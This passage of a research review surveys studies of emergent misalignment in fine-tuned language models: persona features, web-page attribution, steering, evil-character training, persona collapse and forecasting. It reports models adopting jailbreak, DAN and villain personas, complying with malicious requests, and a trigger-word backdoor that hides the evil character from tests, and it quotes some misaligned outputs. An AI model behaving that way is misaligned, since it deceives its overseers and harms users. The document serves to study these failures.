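Wang and colleagues took their examples from a public collection of web pages, not from GPT-4o's own pretraining data, and did not test whether such pages could make a model misaligned. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) examined both where the features come from and whether such pages could cause misalignment. It used four open models already trained as assistants: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

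For each model, they fine-tuned one copy on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and another on good advice in the same subject. The harmful advice produced misalignment rates of 17–35%, and the good advice never more than 0.4%. These rates come from Betley and colleagues' eight hand-picked questions, so a broader test would probably give lower ones. They then calculated for each feature:

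shift = average activation after bad advice − average activation after good advice

Comparing two fine-tuned copies removes changes caused merely by training on medicine or law. Features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and roleplay rose in every model, while those for refusals, empathy and the Assistant's identity fell. Most of the features with large shifts had no obvious connection with alignment and concerned things like conversation structure. The researchers read descriptions of the features and chose 25 to 39 per model to test by steering.

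About a fifth of these features made a well-behaved model misaligned while leaving at least 90% of its answers coherent. The strongest was a "harmful jailbreak persona" in Gemma 3, which raised the misalignment rate to 62%, compared with at most 35% from fine-tuning. Qwen's strongest feature reached only 16%. Features picked at random from those with large shifts almost never had any effect, so a feature's description was some guide to its effect, but the size of its shift was not.

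Steering also reduced misalignment. Weakening one Gemma 2 feature, associated with megalomaniacal declarations, cut the misalignment rate to below 1% after fine-tuning on each of the three kinds of bad advice. Strengthening a Llama feature associated with claims to be an assistant cut the rate after fine-tuning on bad medical advice from 23% to under 2%. Emergent misalignment may therefore involve losing the usual Assistant persona as well as gaining a worse one.

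Gemma 2 can also hold several kinds of bad character. The researchers gave it the same prompt and strengthened its three most powerful features in turn, and each produced a different form of misalignment. With one, the model announced "One world, one people, all worshipping me"; with another, it laid down strict rules about gender; with the third, it produced speeches urging a group to rise up. Each feature could bring the misalignment rate to between 31% and 36%, so the rate alone would not distinguish them. An experiment with a single planted character has only one new persona to find, but a model trained on the web can become misaligned in several ways at similar rates, and a result about one may not apply to the others.

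One Gemma 3 feature is directly relevant to Anthropic's explanation because it responds to descriptions of AI in science fiction, especially space colonies and dystopias. Strengthening it produced a misalignment rate of 4%, the lowest among the nine Gemma 3 features that caused misalignment. But weakening it in the misaligned copies of the model lowered their rates from 25–35% to 4–9%. Fictional AIs therefore seem to contribute to this model's misalignment, though strengthening the feature alone doesn't cause much of it.

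The jailbreak persona that topped the list is a different sort of AI character. It responds to prompts that tell an assistant to become evil or uncensored, and Llama has a feature for one such character, DAN ("Do Anything Now"). Users presumably copy these prompts from one another, so the web's descriptions of DAN may be about as consistent as an experimenter's documents. If so, the web's portrayals of AI are not all blurred, and some are already close to planted characters.

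### Ranking a million web pages

To find the pages that activate these features, Vetter and colleagues ran a million documents from the web-crawl portion of Dolma 3, an open pretraining corpus, through the models. For each of 23 features that had caused misalignment, they ranked the documents by the feature's average activation over all tokens and treated the top 1,000 as typical of that feature.

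Many of the top documents describe dark villains, some on fan sites about fictional characters. Others concern domination and control, including first-person accounts by abuse survivors and reports of vigilantes who present violence as self-defence. Blogs and opinion pieces on politics or morals are also common. Few adult pages activate any given feature, but those that do activate it strongly, sometimes only because their advertising uses the same urgent tone.

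The top documents for the villain and domination features come from a few topics, while those for sarcasm and getting round restrictions are scattered across many. For some of these scattered features, no topic supplies more than 10% of the top documents. Vetter and colleagues suggest that such features may come from a style found across the web rather than from any particular harmful content. Characters overlap strongly here, because a film critic, a political blogger and a cartoon villain can all be sarcastic. A developer who removed documents by subject would miss most of the text written in such a style.

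However, documents concentrated on a few topics don't necessarily agree. A thousand fan-site pages may describe a thousand villains with different aims. The ranking shows what the documents have in common for the model, but the researchers did not measure how similar the characters in them are in other ways.

The choice of features also makes some of these findings less surprising. Vetter and colleagues favoured features whose descriptions mentioned things like manipulation or mockery, and such descriptions come from text that activates the feature. The top documents for a manipulation feature were therefore likely to contain manipulators. The sample is also a poor guide to how common such pages are, because the researchers sampled 24 topics equally, whatever their share of the web.

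### Human documents and generated replies

If the models learned these characters from the pages, fine-tuning on the same pages might bring the characters out. Vetter and colleagues tested this with documents for three features: a jailbreak persona in Gemma 3, speeches urging action in Gemma 2, and abusive control in Llama. From the top 50,000 documents for each feature, they selected those that had a misaligned message and would work as a chatbot's reply. They had a model write a user's question to fit each document and kept the best 1,000 pairs.

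The researchers used these pairs in two ways. In the reformatted version, GPT-4o-mini removed menus, bylines and other web debris but was told to preserve the content, tone and meaning. In the synthetic version, GPT-4o-mini used the document only as a starting point for writing a new question and reply. They repeated both experiments with randomly chosen documents.

The table gives the results for Gemma 3 with 1,000 examples and the highest learning rate. An answer counts as misaligned only if it is reasonably coherent, so the last column divides the misalignment rate by the share of coherent answers.

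| Training examples | Misaligned | Incoherent | Misaligned, among coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human documents, random | 1.67% | 37.08% | 2.7% |
| Human documents, selected and reformatted | 4.58% | 32.08% | 6.7% |
| Synthetic pairs from random documents | 3.96% | 8.75% | 4.3% |
| Synthetic pairs from selected documents | 10.42% | 9.58% | 11.5% |

The 4.58% is the highest rate that reformatted documents produced in any of the three models. With gentler training, the answers stayed more coherent but hardly any were misaligned. Fine-tuning on the raw pages was worse still, and the models often wrote something like a web page instead of answering. Vetter and colleagues conclude that human-written documents don't reliably cause emergent misalignment, whereas synthetic pairs with the same themes do.

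The last column makes the contrast less stark. Some of the incoherent answers might otherwise have been misaligned, and among coherent answers, the synthetic pairs produced misalignment less than twice as often as the human documents. The counts are also small, since 10.42% is 25 answers out of 240 and 4.58% is 11. Even the synthetic pairs were far less effective than the original bad advice, which made between 25% and 35% of Gemma 3's answers misaligned, though it had more than five times as many examples.

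### Why the synthetic pairs worked better

The selected content clearly matters, since synthetic pairs from selected documents produced more misalignment than pairs from random ones in both Gemma models and at both learning rates that allow a comparison. Overall, the odds of a misaligned answer were 2.3 times as high, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 3.5. That interval is too narrow, as Vetter and colleagues acknowledge, because it treats repeated answers to eight questions from a single training run as independent. There is no such comparison for Llama, which gave misaligned answers 6.67% of the time after training on pairs from random documents alone, though 15% of its answers were incoherent.

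A further result suggests that the content of the training data has an effect that doesn't depend on one model's features. When Gemma 2 was trained on the synthetic pairs made for Gemma 3's jailbreak persona, its misalignment rate reached 10.83%, compared with 7.08% for pairs made for its own feature. Gemma 3 was also more misaligned after training on its own pairs than on Gemma 2's. The documents about evil assistants evidently had the stronger effect in both models.

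Reply format is harder to judge. The reformatted documents had questions attached, so the two versions had the same outward form, but a blog post with a question added afterwards wasn't written to answer anyone. By Marks and colleagues' rule, a villain's advice to a user is evidence about the Assistant's character, while a villain's biography written on request provides little such evidence.

Wang and colleagues' experiments with human-written data suggest that a proper question-and-answer format isn't enough to cause misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on datasets that included people's wrong answers to math problems and vulnerable code from public repositories. Misalignment appeared only together with incoherence. Among the fine-tuned versions that gave few incoherent answers, misalignment stayed below 1%, and the toxic persona feature was barely active. Models trained on flawed datasets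 did little worse than those trained on sound ones.

The vulnerable code is a natural counterpart to the insecure code that made GPT-4o misaligned in Betley and colleagues' experiments. One explanation for the different result is that honest mistakes suggest a careless coder rather than a malicious one. Another is that human-written text of any kind is a poor way to change an already trained chatbot.

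Wang and colleagues have some evidence for the second explanation. They had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in four of their datasets as lightly as possible, often with barely noticeable changes. Training on the rewritten replies caused less incoherence and less misalignment, so generated phrasing doesn't cause misalignment by itself. It may let a model learn from the content of a reply without having to imitate an unfamiliar way of writing, which would explain why the synthetic pairs left Gemma 3 mostly coherent.

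The remaining difference, consistency, is the most relevant to planted characters. A thousand web pages have roughly a thousand authors, but GPT-4o-mini wrote every synthetic reply, with the same instruction to keep dark material and leave out warnings. A model that infers who is speaking could therefore attribute all the replies to one speaker, whereas the pages come from many speakers with one thing in common. Similarly, in Krestnikov's small models, a single false rule competed with the truth much better than scattered errors did.

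Consistency of voice can't be the whole explanation, because the pairs from random documents share the same writer and instructions but had much less effect. A consistent voice and consistently bad content together would fit all four rows of the table. But the synthetic pairs differ from the reformatted documents in voice, phrasing and directness, and Vetter and colleagues did not measure the consistency of either set. They propose testing replies that people write in a chatbot's format, which would separate format from generated phrasing. If one person wrote half of those replies and hundreds of people wrote the rest, the same experiment could also test consistency.

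Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the Assistant, and that synthetic replies are an efficient way to point to it. This would be the same persona binding that Minder and colleagues needed for their planted character. Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment in o3-mini, a reasoning model, using reinforcement learning that rewarded only wrong answers. A reward contains far less information than thousands of written replies, which makes it more plausible that the model already had a bad character available. The model sometimes named a bad character in its reasoning, such as a "bad boy" persona.

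### What the attribution leaves open

These results don't establish that the models learned to be villainous from villains in web text. The developers of the four models haven't published their pretraining data, so Vetter and colleagues used Dolma 3 as a proxy. Dolma 3 and the unpublished data probably both consist largely of web pages with similar contents, but nobody knows whether a given model was trained on a given page in the ranking.

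The more serious limit is that the attribution is correlational. A feature's response to a page shows that the page resembles what the feature represents, not that the model learned the feature from it. The same feature would presumably respond to a villain in a novel published after the model was trained. Fine-tuning on the top 1,000 pages strengthened the corresponding feature in 21 of 23 cases, but this too shows only that the pages can activate something the model already has.

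A direct test would remove such pages from pretraining, or add more of them, and check whether the feature and the misalignment change. Vetter and colleagues could not afford to run this test. Tice and colleagues came closest with a filtered model, which still became emergently misaligned, but their filter left most texts about human villains in place.

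## Fine-tuning that draws on characters learned only from web text

Vetter and colleagues started with misaligned models and looked for web pages that resemble the models' bad characters. A forecaster does the opposite, predicting from a set of fine-tuning examples which character the Assistant will come to resemble. If nobody planted the candidate characters, the forecaster has to guess how the web describes them, which is easiest when the character is a famous person.

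### Famous people

In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model on harmless biographical facts can make it adopt Hitler's persona. Gautam, Shah and colleagues write in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) that each such fact is innocuous by itself and that the persona emerges only as the facts accumulate. They add that Berczi and colleagues (2026) produced the same effect by putting the facts in the prompt instead of fine-tuning on them.

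Selection explains this result well. Suppose a model can imitate 100,000 people, and each fact fits one in five of them. If the facts are independent, about seven are enough to leave a single candidate. Real facts about a life are correlated, so more would be needed, but a modest number should still be enough. Once the model has identified Hitler, his other traits are in little doubt, even if no training example mentions them, because texts about him agree on what he did and believed. By the same reasoning, this kind of fine-tuning should fail for people the model has learned little about, because it could neither identify them from the facts nor fill in their other traits.

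Famous people are more like planted characters than most characters in web text are, on all four of the differences between the two. Descriptions of a famous person are fairly consistent, few other people share the same combination of traits, the texts give a name, and there are enough texts to compete with everything else in pretraining. The Hitler result therefore shows that a character nobody planted can behave much like a planted one, but it doesn't show which of these four features are necessary. People described consistently but in only a few texts would be a useful comparison.

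Vague character types, such as the careless assistant and the malicious one, have no biographies. Both write insecure code, so more examples of such code don't help tell them apart. By contrast, each new fact about Hitler rules out more of the other candidates.

Even with famous people, knowing the character may not be enough to predict whether the Assistant adopts it. Gautam and colleagues tested 44 personas, including harmful historical figures, fictional villains and harmless cultural icons. They gave Gemma 3 27B, an open model, up to 32 facts about one persona, then asked about its identity and values. They also trained the model on 200 prompts with facts about Hitler and 200 ordinary instructions, teaching it to answer as it would have without the facts. In two of the four versions of this training, the model stopped adopting any of the 44 personas, although Hitler was the only one in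 the training prompts.

The training is unlikely to have changed what the model knew about the other 43 people. It may have weakened a general readiness to adopt whichever persona the facts suggest, much like the switching mechanism in Marks and colleagues' "router" view. Or the model may simply have learned to ignore biographical facts placed before a question. In either case, two models with the same knowledge of Hitler could react differently to the same facts, and the formula for selection has no term for this difference.

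### An evil character compared with wrong advice

If fine-tuning works through characters, examples that clearly express one character should change a model more than examples that are merely wrong. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, tested this on two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. They had GPT-5 answer users' questions about health, careers and car maintenance as an evil, sycophantic or hallucinating assistant, with 6,000 replies per character in each field. For comparison, they used the incorrect advice from Wang and colleagues' study, which was written without any instruction to express a character.

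Models trained on the evil replies became clearly misaligned across a varied set of questions, while those trained on incorrect advice scored near zero for misalignment. Training on incorrect advice also lowered MMLU scores in every subject group, but training on the evil replies hardly affected them. This makes sense if models learned to give wrong answers from the incorrect advice, but learned from the evil replies to act like a malicious adviser, who may still know the right answers.

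The evil character also made the models easier to misuse. Su and colleagues wrote prompts that suited the character's outlook without using obvious role-play terms. Given 100 malicious requests framed this way, the evil version of Llama gave usable harmful instructions 76% of the time and the evil version of Qwen 81%, compared with 1% and 0% for the original models.

The character can also stay hidden. In another experiment, Su and colleagues trained each model on 500 malicious replies to prompts with a trigger word and 500 good replies to the same prompts without it. With the trigger, the evil character's success rate on these attacks was 89% in Llama and 95% in Qwen. Without it, the models refused 95% and 97% of malicious requests, so a test that never includes the trigger would show an ordinary Assistant.

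The near-zero result for incorrect advice conflicts with other studies. Wang and colleagues made GPT-4o misaligned by fine-tuning it on bad advice. Vetter and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models Su and colleagues used, on harmful medical advice and found a misalignment rate of 23%.

Scoring probably explains part of the difference. Su and colleagues' judge counts an answer as misaligned only if it shows clear intent to harm or control people, or promotes illegal or plainly unethical acts, so advice that is merely wrong doesn't count. Such a choice can matter a lot. Mukherjee and colleagues scored about 547,000 answers to medical and do-it-yourself questions twice, once with their own definition of unsafe advice and once with Betley and colleagues' stricter standard for misalignment. They found 25.4% of the answers unsafe by their own definition, but only 4.3% misaligned by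 the stricter standard. On do-it-yourself questions, the rates for models trained on bad medical advice and models trained on good medical advice differed by 34 to 96 percentage points under their own definition, but by at most 10 points under the stricter one.

However, Su and colleagues based their definition on Betley and colleagues' work, so scoring may not account for the whole gap. Su and colleagues also used a different judge model and different advice from Vetter and colleagues, and asked a wider set of questions than the eight that Vetter and colleagues took from Betley and colleagues. They report an average score from 0 to 100 instead of a rate, and an average can stay low even if a few answers are very bad. Nobody has scored both studies' answers the same way, so it isn't clear how much each difference contributes to the gap.

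The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of consistency. GPT-5 was instructed to write the evil character with "overt malice", so each reply is much stronger evidence of a villain than wrong advice is. Selection would predict a larger effect from such replies even if the villains had nothing else in common. To test consistency, researchers would need two equally malicious datasets, one written as a single villain and the other as many villains with different motives and manners.

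This character is also not entirely a product of web text. Su and colleagues trained the models on thousands of malicious replies and then tested for malice, so the models had to extend the trait to new subjects but did not have to infer it from anything else. In that respect, the experiment is closer to planting a character than the insecure code experiment was. Even so, the evil trait was weaker outside the training subject than the sycophantic and hallucinating traits were.

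### Damage to the characters themselves

The selection hypothesis assumes that fine-tuning changes which character the Assistant resembles and leaves the characters intact. Costa and Vicente challenge this in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, proposing that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to represent different characters and keep them apart. They call this damage persona-model collapse, and it could happen with or without selection.

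They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models. Each had a version fine-tuned on Betley and colleagues' insecure code and another fine-tuned on matching secure code. They asked every version to play 100 ordinary characters, such as a senior tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants. Each character rated 30 statements about morality from 0 to 5, ten times each, with nearly deterministic sampling.

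They used these ratings to calculate susceptibility and robustness. Susceptibility measures how far apart the characters are. It is the standard deviation of the 100 characters' average ratings for each statement, averaged over the statements. Robustness measures how stable each character is. It is 1 divided by the average standard deviation of a character's ten ratings of one statement. They also measured how far the overall distribution of ratings moved, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.

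| Measure | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in the distribution of ratings, average of four models | 0.57 bits | 2.03 bits |
| Change in robustness, average of four models | −60% | −75% |
| GPT-4o ratings of 0 or 5 (19% before fine-tuning) | 48% | 73% |
| GPT-4o characters' answers that varied by four points or more, out of 3,000 (none before) | 2 | 109 |

After training on insecure code, the characters gave more extreme ratings and contradicted themselves more often. Much of this instability comes from fine-tuning of any kind, since training on secure code also reduced robustness by 60%. But the averages understate the gap between secure and insecure code, because robustness is the reciprocal of how much ratings vary. A 60% fall means that ratings vary about two and a half times as much as before, and a 75% fall means four times as much.

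The models had not simply become less capable. Their scores on a sample of MMLU questions did not fall detectably, and every version of GPT-4o gave the right answer all 300 times when asked to look up a number in a table. The pattern also appeared when GPT-4o's characters answered a personality questionnaire. Training on harmful medical, financial and sports advice had a weaker effect, raising susceptibility by 4–16%, compared with 37–112% for insecure code, though the training settings also differed.

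Susceptibility rose by 70% on average after training on insecure code, meaning that the characters' average answers became more different from one another. This fits awkwardly with the idea of collapse, because confusing the characters should make their average answers more alike. Costa and Vicente interpret the rise as a loss of nuance, since characters who use only the ends of the scale will be further apart. That is plausible, but it means that the model can still crudely distinguish between the characters.

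The unstable answers could also come from selection. With Costa and Vicente's settings, a model that prefers one rating to another by 60% to 40% gives the preferred rating about 98% of the time. For a character to alternate between 0 and 5, the model must therefore assign the two ratings nearly equal probability. A damaged character might produce this, but so might an intact tour guide played by an Assistant that is undecided between being a sincere performer and a malicious one.

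Costa and Vicente give two arguments that selection isn't the full explanation. The first is that the fine-tuned Assistant doesn't resemble the villains they tried. They asked the original versions of three models to play eight toxic characters, including a corrupt gang enforcer and a vengeful prison guard, and in these roles the models rated care and fairness low. After fine-tuning on insecure code, the same models, answering without a role, still rated care and fairness highly and rated most other moral concerns higher than before. This rules out only those eight villains, which GPT-5.4 wrote and which are fairly extreme. A character who agrees with almost any statement would match the fine-tuned models better.

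The other argument concerns the models' internal activations. Costa and Vicente prompted one of the Qwen models with 1,000 personas and recorded its state for each. They then calculated the participation ratio, which estimates how many directions the differences between personas occupy:

participation ratio = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

Here λᵢ is the variance along direction i. The ratio is n if the personas differ equally along n directions, and 1 if they differ along only one. Moving every persona the same distance towards a villain would leave the ratio unchanged. Training on insecure code lowered it by 10.5% in the last layer, about 7 percentage points more than training on secure code did. But averaged over all 94 layers, the difference was only half a percentage point, and there was one training run of each kind. Costa and Vicente also accept that selection might change the model in more complicated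 ways than moving every persona equally.

There is reasonably good evidence that fine-tuning changes the other characters, but weaker evidence that they collapse. Even a change short of collapse is a problem for a forecaster, because the formula for selection multiplies each character's weight by that character's rate of power-seeking, or of whatever trait is of interest. If fine-tuning changes the rates as well as the weights, the formula would give the wrong answer even with a perfect description of the web's characters. An experiment that plants one character and tests only for that character would not detect the change.

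Costa and Vicente suggest a way to separate selection from collapse. Researchers could fine-tune a model on harmful data while also training it to keep its original answers when it plays other characters. If the Assistant still became malicious, selection would be possible without collapse.

### How far a known persona spreads

Forecasts are more successful when researchers already know which persona to look for. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the rate of unsafe or sycophantic answers in the field of training predicts the rate in other fields, because the two rates, once transformed, lie close to a straight line. To test the line on new models, they fitted it to four models and used it to predict the rates for the fifth. The typical error was about 10 percentage points for both traits.

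The forecasts for unsafe advice were less dependable. In 7 of 50 tests, they were worse than guessing the fifth model's own average. The main exception was OLMo-3 7B, whose slope for medical questions after training on reckless advice about extreme sports was 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models.

Common ways of restraining fine-tuning hardly change the slope. Mukherjee and colleagues tried limiting the size of the update with low-rank adapters, which train a small set of added parameters, and with weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero. Both reduced the persona's spread mainly because the model learned less of it. Training only the last three layers did change the slope. These models were compared with models in which only the first layers were trained, in pairs that gave unsafe advice equally often in the field of training. When both models in a pair did so at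 least half the time, the one with only its last layers trained generally gave less unsafe advice in other fields, with a median difference of 28 percentage points. Across all pairs, including many that had learned little, the median difference was 2 points.

This dependence on layers may be weaker evidence against selection than it seemed, because Mukherjee and colleagues found the same pattern in a task that has nothing to do with personas. They trained a Qwen model to answer questions about Wikipedia passages and tested it on passages from other sources and in other languages. What the model learned again carried over less when they trained only later layers. The pattern may therefore be a general feature of fine-tuning, in which case we can infer little from it about whether characters are involved, though sycophancy remains an exception.

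The line is of limited practical use because someone has to fit it first. That means choosing a trait, fine-tuning several models and measuring the trait both inside and outside the field of training. The fitted line then gives a forecast for that trait and that pair of fields.

### Which persona appears

Researchers can't tell from the line which persona to measure. Suppose a model gives unsafe medical advice 60% of the time. Mukherjee and colleagues can estimate how often it will give unsafe advice about power tools, but a careless adviser and a murderous one could give unsafe advice equally often. If the model also started to praise dictators, it would stay on the line, and nobody would notice unless they asked it about dictators.

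*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) comes closer to testing whether people can make the harder kind of forecast. The researchers built fine-tuning datasets that each produce a chosen behaviour in Qwen3 1.7B, a very small model, and asked auditors to pick the side effect from several options. The researchers also trained five other models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on every dataset.

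Overall, 72% of the datasets had the same side effect in all five. The figure was 84% for datasets whose effects the auditors identified correctly and 53% for those whose effects no auditor identified. Transfer also varied with the behaviour, from 85% for one labelled "nineteenth century" to 55% for one labelled "drunk driving".

Persona selection could explain why more surprising side effects transfer less often between models. If a dataset points to a character familiar from web text, an auditor can recognise it and other models will probably have learned it too. A side effect that no auditor expects is more likely to depend on something peculiar to one model. Persona selection would then be most reliable where people can already guess the side effect. Yet about half of the most surprising datasets produced their side effects in every model, so models seem to share some associations that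 people don't easily see.

The auditors also had an easier task than a forecaster usually has, because they chose from a list. A developer about to fine-tune a model on customer-service transcripts has no list of personas that might appear.

Another approach forecasts which questions will get harmful answers without naming any persona. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) measures how similar the model's internal representations of different texts are. According to Costa and Vicente, it finds that a question's distance from the centre of the training data, measured before fine-tuning, predicts whether the fine-tuned model answers it harmfully. Prompting a model to act as an evil persona produces a different relationship between distance and harm. If fine-tuning had simply turned the Assistant into an evil character, the two relationships should be similar. This suggests that a forecaster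 should consider the subject of a question as well as the character answering it, though the comparison is not decisive because a prompted villain and a fine-tuned one may differ in other ways.

### How strong the evidence is

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that research on human-like misalignment, such as deception, self-preservation and emergent misalignment, needs stronger evidence for its claims. Many studies of emergent misalignment use about 50 questions or fewer, and some use fewer than 10. Many also rely on a judge model whose instructions include leading phrases such as "I am worried it might be harmful".

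Gupta and colleagues rescored existing answers from fine-tuned models to test how much scoring matters. The misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the judge model and on whether an answer exactly at the threshold counted. Two studies could therefore report rates that differ threefold even if their models behaved identically. Comparisons within one study are safer because the same judge scores both sets of answers.

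Gupta and colleagues also tested whether training data has to be harmful to cause misalignment. They repeated two earlier experiments, one by Woodruff and one by Bostock, fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on unpopular aesthetic tastes in the first and on scatological material in the second. Of the coherent answers, 5.9% were misaligned after the first and 4.5% after the second. They suggest that any sufficiently unusual training data may erode a model's safety training, and that researchers should subtract this effect before attributing misalignment to a persona.

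This baseline makes small effects look doubtful. In Vetter and colleagues' experiment, web pages selected for a bad character made 6.7% of Gemma 3's coherent answers misaligned, barely above the baseline, though the models and judges differ. The baseline casts much less doubt on larger effects, such as the 17–35% rates that the same researchers produced with harmful advice. A persona could also be responsible for some of the baseline's misaligned answers, because people in web text who delight in scatological jokes or in disliking what everyone else likes may overlap with people who enjoy provoking others.

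Gupta and colleagues distinguish three kinds of evidence. Behavioural evidence shows what a model does in a given test, functional evidence shows that the behaviour has consequences in realistic use, and causal evidence shows why it happens. By these definitions, Mukherjee and colleagues' line is behavioural evidence, not a claim about causes. Su and colleagues show by experiment that malicious replies have a larger effect than incorrect ones, but they acknowledge that their evidence for an internal "character" is a correlation with activations. Costa and Vicente's evidence for damaged representations is also correlational. Studies that steer persona features provide stronger evidence about causes, because they intervene on the supposed cause and observe the change in behaviour.

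One objection to such standards is that waiting for proof can be dangerous. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies demanded more evidence for years while their products did harm. Gupta and colleagues respond that behavioural evidence is enough to justify monitoring, outside evaluation and incident reporting, and that they object only to describing an uncertain explanation as settled. They also value exploratory research, as long as researchers label it as exploratory. By that standard, a developer whose model became malicious after fine-tuning on bad code would have good reason to withhold the model, but not yet to announce which characters in the pretraining text caused the change.
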